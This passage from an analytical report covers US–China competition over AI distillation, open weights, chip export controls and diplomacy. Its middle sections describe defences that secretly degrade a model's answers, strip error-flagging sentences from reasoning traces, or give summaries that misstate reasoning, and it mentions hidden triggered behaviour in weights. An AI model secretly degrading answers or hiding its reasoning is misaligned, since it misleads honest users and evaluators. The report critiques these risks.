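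OpenAI had begun blocking API requests from China in July 2024, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to the country. Anthropic's ban was new in that it depended on who owned the customer. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the ban could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that gives up so much income probably believes at least some of its stated reasons. The ban didn't keep out the distillers Anthropic reported in 2026, who bought access through resellers.

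After discovering those campaigns, Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students, researchers and small companies now face more checks too.

### Defences against copying and against misuse

Many of these measures hinder several kinds of unwanted users at once, so a company's reasons for adopting them are hard to infer from their effects.

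| Measure | Distillation | Theft of weights or secrets | Harmful use by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or summarising reasoning | Hinders it | No effect | Keeps unsafe text in the traces from users |
| Identity checks | Hinder it if distillers can't find enough people to verify | No effect | Hinder it |
| Tenting and offline systems | No effect | Hinder it | No effect |
| Bar on Chinese-owned companies | Hinders it, except through resellers | No effect | Hinders use by China's military and intelligence services |
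| Release to selected customers only | Hinders it strongly | Little effect | Hinders it strongly |

Claude Mythos is the best-known example of a selective release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to chosen organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Anthropic investigated claims of unauthorised access to Mythos.

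The limited release of Mythos is much better evidence that Anthropic was concerned about hacking than that it was concerned about copying. Anthropic's partners in the release programme, called Glasswing, include Google, one of its closest competitors. A company that was mainly worried about rivals learning from the model would be very unlikely to include one. Restricting access does make a model harder to distil, because distillers learn by querying it, and Epoch AI notes that frontier companies could use such restrictions to hinder followers.

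Restrictions also lose companies some business. Toner told the Senate that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Hiding Gemini's traces annoyed paying developers, and each extra identity check gives customers a reason to try another provider. This may be why companies have been interested in less visible defences.

### Altering answers to spoil a student's training

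A developer can leave a model's reasoning visible but change the text so that a student learns less from it. In the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, the developer uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each token the teacher might write next, the method estimates how much training on that token would harm the stand-in. It then adds this estimate to the teacher's own score for the token:

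z′_i = z_i + λ · d_i

Here z_i is the teacher's score for token i, d_i is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defence. The teacher converts the new scores into probabilities as usual. Suppose it would normally begin a sentence with "Add" 60% of the time and "First" 40% of the time. If λ · d is 1 for "First" and 0 for "Add", it now writes "First" 64% of the time. Either word would suit a human reader, but many such changes together can make the text poor training data.

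Readers often notice the changes too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that models using this method sometimes switched languages partway through an English problem or gave a correct answer after meaningless reasoning. The stand-in must also run alongside the teacher for every token, which makes each answer more expensive. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes traces with broken grammar, nonsense words and endless repetition. Another method, which retrains part of the teacher, produced traces that changed the subject abruptly. Such text annoys honest users, and distillers can easily spot and discard it.

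Newer methods try to do less damage. Dao and colleagues train a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so the stand-in doesn't have to run while customers wait. The developer can set the add-on's strength from 0, which leaves the original model unchanged, to 1. Hartman and colleagues let the teacher finish, then delete a limited number of sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The final answer stays the same and the remaining text is readable, but someone reading the trace to check the model's work may not see the sentence that flagged an error.

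Hartman and colleagues also mention a method aimed at large networks of accounts. When many accounts send similar prompts, the teacher uses the same random choices for all of them, so the distiller gets less varied answers for its money, while a customer with one account sees nothing unusual.

Hartman and colleagues tested their defence on student models of at most about three billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of K3, so its effect on a large developer's model is uncertain. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues also report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such defences weaken when the student is trained further.

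The big companies already use summaries of a model's reasoning as a defence, but Hartman and colleagues cite research showing that a summary can include claims that weren't in the reasoning or leave out an important step. A doctor or engineer who relies on the summary to check an answer may therefore be misled about how the model reached it.

### Worse answers without warning

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make copying less worthwhile. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but still correct ways of reaching an answer, and variations in style. The developer would not tell the account holder about the changes. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, calls this the most striking recommendation in the advisory.

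The agencies want secrecy because a distiller who knew about the change could switch to another account. They allege that Chinese companies already check answer quality for signs of such defences and automatically change routes when a provider blocks them. But the advisory says safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told about any changes.

Distillers are hard to tell from honest customers who send a lot of similar requests. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 25,000 of them run by distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 9,750 honest customers. If the provider secretly gave every flagged account worse answers, about 30% of the accounts affected would belong to honest customers. Customers can complain if the provider closes their accounts by mistake, but those who secretly get worse answers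 will probably blame the model or never notice, and will keep paying full price.

The exception for evaluators helps only if the provider knows who they are. If a tester signs up as an ordinary customer to see what ordinary customers get, the provider might take them for a distiller and give them a deliberately weakened model, whose results they would then publish. SecureWorld adds that the advisory itself gives every heavy user a reason to wonder whether their answers are worse than they should be.

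Anthropic had said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The agencies' proposal makes that promise harder to keep, because legitimate customers would be protected only if the detector rarely made mistakes. A developer also has to ask customers for more trust as its defences come closer to altering answers in secret.

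### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta was the most prominent American company to take the opposite course. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time, and Mark Zuckerberg defended the decision in an essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. According to Epoch AI, he argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer when many people examine them, and improve with outside developers' help.

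Zuckerberg gave commercial reasons too. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away doesn't cost it the income that OpenAI would lose. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps had depended on Apple's phones.

Zuckerberg's answer to the objection that open models would benefit China was that secrecy wouldn't work. The weights of a large model fit on a thumb drive, he wrote, and most technology companies would struggle to protect them from spies. He concluded that closing models would hold back America and its allies without keeping the technology from China. This is one of the few cases in which a leading developer gave leakage as a reason to share. But Zuckerberg wanted the United States to stay ahead by building a large community around open American models, and he didn't propose that anyone slow down.

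The Llama 3.1 licence let users train other models on Llama's answers, which Meta had previously forbidden. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta to use Llama. In practice, this applied to a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it for gathering and analysing intelligence. They found that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Reuters did not establish that the army used it. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

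Meta said the Chinese military's use of Llama was unauthorised and dismissed the role of a single outdated model as irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI. A few days later it responded by making an exception to its ban on military use for American defence agencies and their contractors. It did not close Llama or seek an agreement with anyone.

### R1 makes open weights popular

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes this fast, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting strength lay in its staff and what they learned, and that publishing their work brought respect and attracted talent. Faced with the same problem as OpenAI, Liang drew the opposite conclusion, that a company loses little by giving away a model rivals will soon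 match anyway.

Epoch AI reports that several Chinese developers followed DeepSeek's example after R1's success and released open models. One was Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models were better. In February 2025 he told investors that DeepSeek had taught Baidu how much publishing a company's best models can help their adoption. Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models that June. Moonshot, which had kept the models behind its earlier Kimi chatbots closed, published Kimi K2 in July.

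OpenAI also became more open, but to a lesser extent. The day Weil discussed reasoning traces on Reddit, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their licence allows commercial use by anyone, and users can see the models' full reasoning.

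Altman told CNBC that the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models if OpenAI had not released its own, and that this was a factor in the decision. R1 thus made OpenAI more open, but only with models weaker than its best. OpenAI continued to hide the reasoning of the models it sold and was tightening control over its best ones. The free models competed with DeepSeek's, and the restrictions made the paid models harder to copy, so both protected OpenAI's position.

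The most capable open weights still come from China. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, along with a technical report and some of the software the model runs on. According to The Decoder, this software includes fast attention programs, a library that lets K3's expert subnetworks exchange data between chips, and tools for running AI agents on a large scale. Competitors can reuse the software for their own models, so the release gives them more than the weights alone would.

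Open weights can also come with conditions that serve the developer. Moonshot based its licence for K2 on the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This condition does not affect small companies, but it gets Moonshot free advertising from any large company that builds on K2.

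### Meta and Alibaba hold back their best models

By 2026 two of the main suppliers of open weights had become less willing to release them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as AI approached superintelligence. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta had discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest of its open Llama 4 models, for a closed one and planned to keep its next generation of models closed too. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights and said that it hoped to open later versions.

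Meta had several possible motives for becoming less open. It had spent heavily on staff and data centres and might want to earn some of that back by selling access. The Llama 4 models had also disappointed users, so the open approach looked less successful than it had in 2024. CNBC reported in December 2025 that some people at Meta were annoyed that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's design in R1. Being copied may therefore have made Meta somewhat more secretive, although Meta had published the design for others to use and the report doesn't show that this annoyance was the deciding factor.

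Alibaba also began to withhold its strongest models from open release. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only as a paid service, and in April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that it was moving further in that direction. It still publishes smaller Qwen models, which can attract customers to its large cloud business while the best model earns money directly. There is no public evidence that Alibaba held back its models because competitors had copied them.

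### American companies that build on Chinese models

Chinese developers gained many users from their openness, including in the United States. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report that Qwen's share of newly adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

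That figure counts adapted models, many of which few people use, so it is weak evidence of how much American business depends on Qwen. Sequoia also believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products, but presents this as an impression. The firm invests in American AI companies, including Reflection, one of the open-model developers it praises, and would benefit if Washington helped them. The direction of the trend is still clear.

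Some American developers also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, trained Inkling's base model itself but began the fine-tuning with text from Kimi K2.5. Sequoia points out that the company could do this lawfully with Kimi but not with Claude or GPT, whose terms forbid it.

If Moonshot, a Beijing company, trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic and the US agencies allege, Thinking Machines may have acquired some of Claude's abilities through Kimi. Anthropic's terms would then have stopped an American company from learning from Claude directly but not indirectly, and given Moonshot some influence over what it learned. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K2.5 came from Claude.

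Relying on these models carries risks. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep running it, but will fall behind if Chinese developers stop publishing new versions. Sequoia also notes that even with the weights, a company can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs. Sequoia doesn't accuse any Chinese developer of planting such behaviour, but considers the risk unacceptable for defence and critical infrastructure. Some politicians have proposed banning Chinese models from certain uses.

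Sequoia would prefer a legal way for American companies to learn from American models. Anthropic or OpenAI could sell verified companies the right to train on a model's answers, perhaps some time after the model's release. The seller would meter and audit the buyers' use, and could exclude dangerous skills in biology and hacking. If AI developers didn't offer this voluntarily, the government could make it a condition of large AI contracts.

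Such a scheme would license some copying, and the leader would earn something from it. But Sequoia would open it only to Western and allied companies while making distillation harder for Chinese ones. Buyers would pay and accept audits, but they wouldn't have to slow down or do more safety work.

### Is publishing weights a form of cooperation?

Publishing weights helps competitors. Anyone can study Kimi's design, improve DeepSeek's training method or build a product on Qwen, and American developers have done so. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described openness as a matter of culture more than business. He may well have meant it, since DeepSeek kept publishing detailed methods after R1 made it famous.

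But none of these companies made its openness depend on what its rivals did. Zuckerberg wanted other developers to build on Llama, Li wanted more people to use Baidu's models, and Altman wanted to keep Chinese models from becoming the standard. Each expected to gain from publishing even if everyone else stayed closed. An agreement between rivals would include conditions. For example, DeepSeek might offer to delay publishing a model with dangerous skills if OpenAI accepted the same safety tests.

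One-sided openness also doesn't have the calming effect that Gan found in a model where every company publishes its findings at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish while keeping their own best methods secret. They can still get ahead, so they have a reason to race. A free model that is nearly as good may increase the pressure on them, because customers will pay for a closed model only if it is clearly better.

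Giving away weights suits a company that is behind. It can't charge as much as the leader, but it can win users, attract researchers and force the leader to lower its prices. Once it has a model that customers would pay a premium for, it has more to lose by publishing the weights. Meta and Alibaba became more closed as they tried to sell their best models, and OpenAI published the weights only of models weaker than its best. Even Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights.

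These companies' behaviour therefore fits competition better than cooperation, though neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has yet had the world's best model and had to decide whether to publish it. If one of them overtook Anthropic and OpenAI and still published its weights and methods straight away, it would give up an advantage that the American leaders have so far chosen to keep.

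## Did governments respond with controls or with talks?

Governments used both controls and talks. The United States tightened limits on China's access to chips, threatened distillers with sanctions and made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also met three times in 2026, and their governments opened a dialogue on the risks of AI. By early December, most American controls in force applied to chips, and neither government had announced an agreement on copying or on the pace of AI development.

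### The chip rules after R1

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained R1 on one of these, the H800, which the US government barred from sale to China in October 2023. Nvidia then offered China the much slower H20.

In April 2025, three months after R1's release, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of Chinese buyers using the chips in a supercomputer. R1 may have made officials more anxious about Chinese AI in general, but the reason they gave did not concern copying.

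A month later the Commerce Department abandoned a broader rule from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The licence requirement addressed leakage through the transfer of weights, but it would not have stopped a customer abroad from collecting a model's answers.

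Washington then loosened the rules for China too. In July 2025 it agreed to license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's raw speed, in return for a 25% share. Officials argued that Chinese developers would otherwise switch to Chinese chips and stop depending on American technology. The US agencies later said that several Chinese distillation campaigns were under way during the same months.

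In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

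### The April memo and the model-theft bill

The US government first responded formally to distillation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios issued a memo to federal agencies, NSTM-4. The memo took effect at once and contains four commitments, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The government would tell American AI companies what it knew about distillers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Kratsios also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and that distilled models don't fully match the models they copy.

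None of this penalises anyone. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares the commitments to measures that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. The think tank IAPS is more favourable, calling the memo a meaningful first step in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), but it criticises the memo for ignoring chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad, and for not specifying which legal powers the government would use against distillers.

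The next day the State Department reportedly instructed American diplomats to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal protest. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "pure slander". The warnings could still help, because some resellers that supply distillers with accounts may operate in third countries, where American officials need local help to shut them down.

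Congress was considering stronger measures. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. The bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would identify companies from China and other listed countries that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the resellers that had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
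2. The government would publish their names on a list of attackers.
3. A committee of several agencies would vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.
4. The president could freeze their property and prohibit transactions with them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions programmes.

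The last step, imposing sanctions, is optional. Just Security considers this a strength because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company closed its fraudulent accounts and let outsiders verify that it had stopped. Automatic sanctions would remove that bargaining power. But a president who valued good relations with Beijing could also use this discretion to do nothing.

The bill could also improve the evidence. It would require officials to report to Congress on each company's methods, any help it received from a government, and the role of distillation in its development. The report could establish which companies trained on which answers, but measuring how much copying contributes would still require a controlled training experiment.

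IAPS wanted Congress to go further by treating model extraction as trade-secret theft, which would allow another set of sanctions, and by barring federal agencies from using models made by the accused companies. It also considered three years of annual reports inadequate for such a fast-changing technology. Cloud companies, by contrast, worried about the cost of checking whether their customers had links to a listed developer.

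After committee approval, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. As far as is publicly known, it had not become law by early December.

### Threats of sanctions after Kimi K3

The administration's language became harsher in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese companies' covert distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Kratsios tried to limit the threat to large, secret campaigns, and described ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios notes that the administration had already considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List before the accusation against Moonshot, because of the risks of their open models.

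As far as is publicly known, the government hasn't carried out the threat. It showed that it can punish Chinese companies for taking American AI technology when it sanctioned Linwei Ding's business network in October. But a jury had already convicted Ding of theft, and no court has ruled on the distillation campaigns.

An Entity List designation might also achieve little. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory, on the list in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI later released GLM-5.2 and, according to the agencies, distilled American models. The designation makes it harder for Z.AI to buy American technology openly, but a distiller that buys access from a reseller under false names doesn't apply for a licence.

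Diplomacy probably contributed to the government's restraint. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expected Trump to avoid a confrontation before his visit to Beijing in May. Uren suspected that NSTM-4 left out chips for the same reason. Trump gave this explanation some support in November, when he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China in order to avoid a "blow up" in relations.

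### The order that took Claude Fable 5 off sale

The US government took its most drastic action over a frontier model against an American company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis of the result as a licensing system in practice.

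The timing is consistent with a connection to copying, since Anthropic's letter about Alibaba was dated 10 June, two days before the withdrawal. Export controls are a natural tool for keeping technology from foreign companies, and for 19 days nobody could distil Fable 5 through Anthropic's ordinary service.

The rest of the evidence suggests that officials were concerned about what the models could do, whoever used them. The withdrawal affected ordinary customers as well as suspected distillers, while older Claude models, which the alleged campaigns had targeted, remained on sale. The government's request to OpenAI fits a general policy on powerful models better than a response to one distillation campaign. Fable 5 returned in July, and three weeks later Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling it. If officials had withdrawn the model mainly to protect it from distillers, they would have needed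 a much better defence before letting it return.

Fear of leakage may still have played some part, but the government has made this hard to judge. In early November it was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### The November rule on rented chips

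The Commerce Department's newest rule, issued on 16 November, tries to close a gap in the chip controls. Export rules traditionally apply when a chip moves from one country to another, so a Chinese developer can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them from Beijing. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries to identify who is using their chips. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also reports further licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion.

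Data centres and chip sellers must investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales already in progress have 90 days to obtain the new licences. The Commerce Department issued the restrictions as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual period for public comment. Newsday reports that the rule took effect immediately, while AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

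The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. The immediate cause was probably a scandal over chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia were examining what had happened to imported servers.

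The rule still matters for companies accused of distillation. Thailand, where Moonshot allegedly obtained its Blackwell servers, is one of the five countries with new licensing requirements. If data centres enforce the rule, a company in Moonshot's position would find it harder to train on any answers it had collected. But it could keep collecting them, because the rule doesn't cover access to American models.

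Congress is considering permanent versions of these restrictions. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, tracking chips after sale, and pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

The table separates the main measures by what they do and where they stood in early December 2026.

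| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Promises information and help to American developers | In effect since 23 April, without penalties |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would name distillers and open the way to sanctions | Approved by a House committee; not known to be law |
| Entity List designation or sanctions for distillation | Would restrict exports to distillers or freeze their property | Threatened in July; not known to have been used |
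| Order on Anthropic's two models | Took the models off the market | Ended on 1 July |
| Rule of 16 November | Restricts the use of American chips by Chinese companies abroad | In force |
| Lawler's bill on remote access | Would extend export controls to rented chips | Passed the House |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Would make American companies report their use of them | Under consideration |

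### Does copying strengthen the case for chip controls?

Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chips. It said Chinese progress depended partly on American models, so it didn't show that the controls had failed. It also argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

That second claim is only partly right. A distiller needs hardly any chips to collect the teacher model's answers, because the teacher's owner runs the computers that generate them. But it does need chips to train a model on those answers and to run that model.

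AsiaOne reports the opposite concern, that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of their American rivals' models. Distillation can also preserve selected skills in smaller models, which need fewer chips to run. A follower with less hardware would then lose less from a chip ban than governments intended.

Which argument is stronger depends on whether distillation multiplies the value of a follower's chips or replaces some of them. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and distillation raises this to the equivalent of 40%. If it does so by making every chip count four times, halving the follower's chips also halves the result. If it supplies a fixed benefit worth 30% of the leader's computing power, the follower keeps that benefit and loses much less:

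| | Follower keeps all its chips | Follower loses half its chips |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 10% | 5% |
| Distillation makes each chip count four times | 40% | 20% |
| Distillation adds a fixed 30% | 40% | 35% |

In the second row, losing half the chips sets the follower back 20 percentage points, compared with 5 without distillation, so Anthropic's conclusion follows. In the third row, the same loss sets the follower back 5 points with or without distillation, and it stays close to the leader despite the controls.

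There is evidence for both the second and third rows. Fine-tuning a small model on good answers can take very little computing power, as it did with Stanford's s1. But a frontier model then goes through extensive reinforcement learning, which takes far more. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, the second row probably describes the leading Chinese developers better. The third may fit a factory or a small company that only wants to copy a narrow skill.

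DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, shows how much chips still matter. According to Uren, DeepSeek tried to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, which caused a long delay. A Chinese blogger attributed V4's inability to handle images to a shortage of computing power and money. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy. If both accounts are right, the controls slowed DeepSeek while it tried to comply but did not stop it from getting the banned chips.

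Uren concludes that chip controls and measures against distillation complement each other, and that loosening chip controls was a mistake because access to chips is America's only structural advantage. "Only" may be an overstatement, since American developers also lead in research, but the case for using both policies doesn't depend on it. Blocking distillation alone leaves followers with chips to develop their own methods, while restricting chips alone lets them use distillation to get more out of the chips they have.

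Chinese critics expect restrictions to backfire in the longer run. Fudan University argues that a crackdown on distillation might deprive developers of good training data at first but then push them to innovate faster. The small number of H200 orders may reflect a similar shift in chips, with Chinese buyers turning to domestic suppliers. It could also reflect the H200's age or pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese, and low orders don't show that Chinese chips have caught up.

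### What would happen to American users of Chinese models?

Any action against Chinese developers would also hurt American companies, because many have built products on those developers' models. The effects would depend on the legal tool and on how a company uses the models. One company might pay Moonshot for access to Kimi through its API. Another might rent servers to a Chinese developer or host its models under a commercial agreement. A third might have downloaded Kimi's weights and run them on its own computers.

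An Entity List designation mainly restricts what Americans may supply to the listed company. The second company would have the most work, because it would have to check what it was exporting and to whom. Blocking sanctions would go further, since the first company could no longer pay Moonshot and the second might have to end its agreement. Even the third could face legal questions about its licence, although Moonshot would receive nothing from it. Just Security recommends careful exceptions and notice periods to limit this disruption.

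Axios says an Entity List designation would effectively bar American access without a licence. Z.AI's experience suggests that the effect on downloaded weights may be smaller. American and British government testers ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, 18 months after the company's designation. Companies might still stop using a listed developer's models to avoid legal risk or bad publicity, even if the rules allowed them to continue.

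Some members of Congress want to reduce that use directly. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling the spread of Chinese open-weight models in American business a security risk. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

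This proposal is narrower than sanctions and would spare most start-ups. It addresses reliance on Chinese models rather than copying. A hospital that replaced Kimi with an American model would depend less on Moonshot, but Moonshot could continue to distil Claude. The measure would discourage copying only if Chinese developers lost enough American users to make copying less worthwhile, and people who download free weights pay those developers little or nothing.

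The disclosure rule the administration is weighing would be milder still. It would help officials learn how widely American companies rely on Chinese models, which they would need to know to estimate how much disruption a ban would cause.

### China drafts export controls of its own

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The list is still a draft, but exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM’s New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

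Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need permission to run a restricted model on servers in another country. The draft would not cover foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. It would therefore do little against distillation of China's own models, because an American company could still send millions of prompts to a restricted model and train on its answers.

Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. That process would still give Beijing a say in whether a developer such as Moonshot could publish the weights of a restricted model, a decision developers now largely make themselves.

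Fear of being copied is therefore a weak explanation for the draft. A government with that fear would have started by restricting APIs or open weights, but the draft exempts APIs and eases the rules for open weights. The draft may have more to do with bargaining. In September the ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, and controls on AI exports would give Beijing something to tighten or relax in negotiations, much as it has done with rare-earth minerals. This is a guess, since the ministry did not describe the draft that way.

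### Distillation on the agenda in Chengdu

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation directly at least once, at the July talks in Chengdu. The Americans warned that collecting their models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese defended distillation as a standard technique and offered only vaguely to act in cases of theft.

That offer was less generous than it sounds, because lawyers disagree about whether distillation can be theft even under American law. China could accept the principle and still deny that any particular campaign met the definition. A workable agreement would have to describe the prohibited conduct, such as opening accounts under false names or returning after a provider has cut off access. Neither side is publicly known to have proposed such an agreement.

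Both governments had things to trade. Washington controls licences for the H200 and decides whether developers go on the Entity List. Beijing can investigate resellers inside China more easily than any foreign police force can. A deal might have allowed Moonshot to buy more chips if it stopped using fraudulent accounts and submitted to inspections. But American leaders would have been giving a close follower more computing power in return for a promise that would be hard to check. The followers, for their part, would have lost a cheap source of training data.

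Intellectual property was still on the agenda before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the main topics were set to be intellectual property and the risks of frontier models.

### What three summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table lists the AI-related outcomes of each meeting.

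| Meeting | Result | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | An agreement to start talks between the governments on AI | Dates and subjects |
| Washington, 24–26 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | According to American officials, human involvement in military decisions and support for "minimum guardrails" | What the guardrails are, and any way to check compliance |

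The May summit produced few major new deals of any kind, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) notes that the dialogue planned there would be the first on AI between the US and China under the Trump administration. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both events took place before R1, so the two governments had reasons to talk about AI that didn't depend on copying.

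In September the United States and China formally named their dialogue and agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

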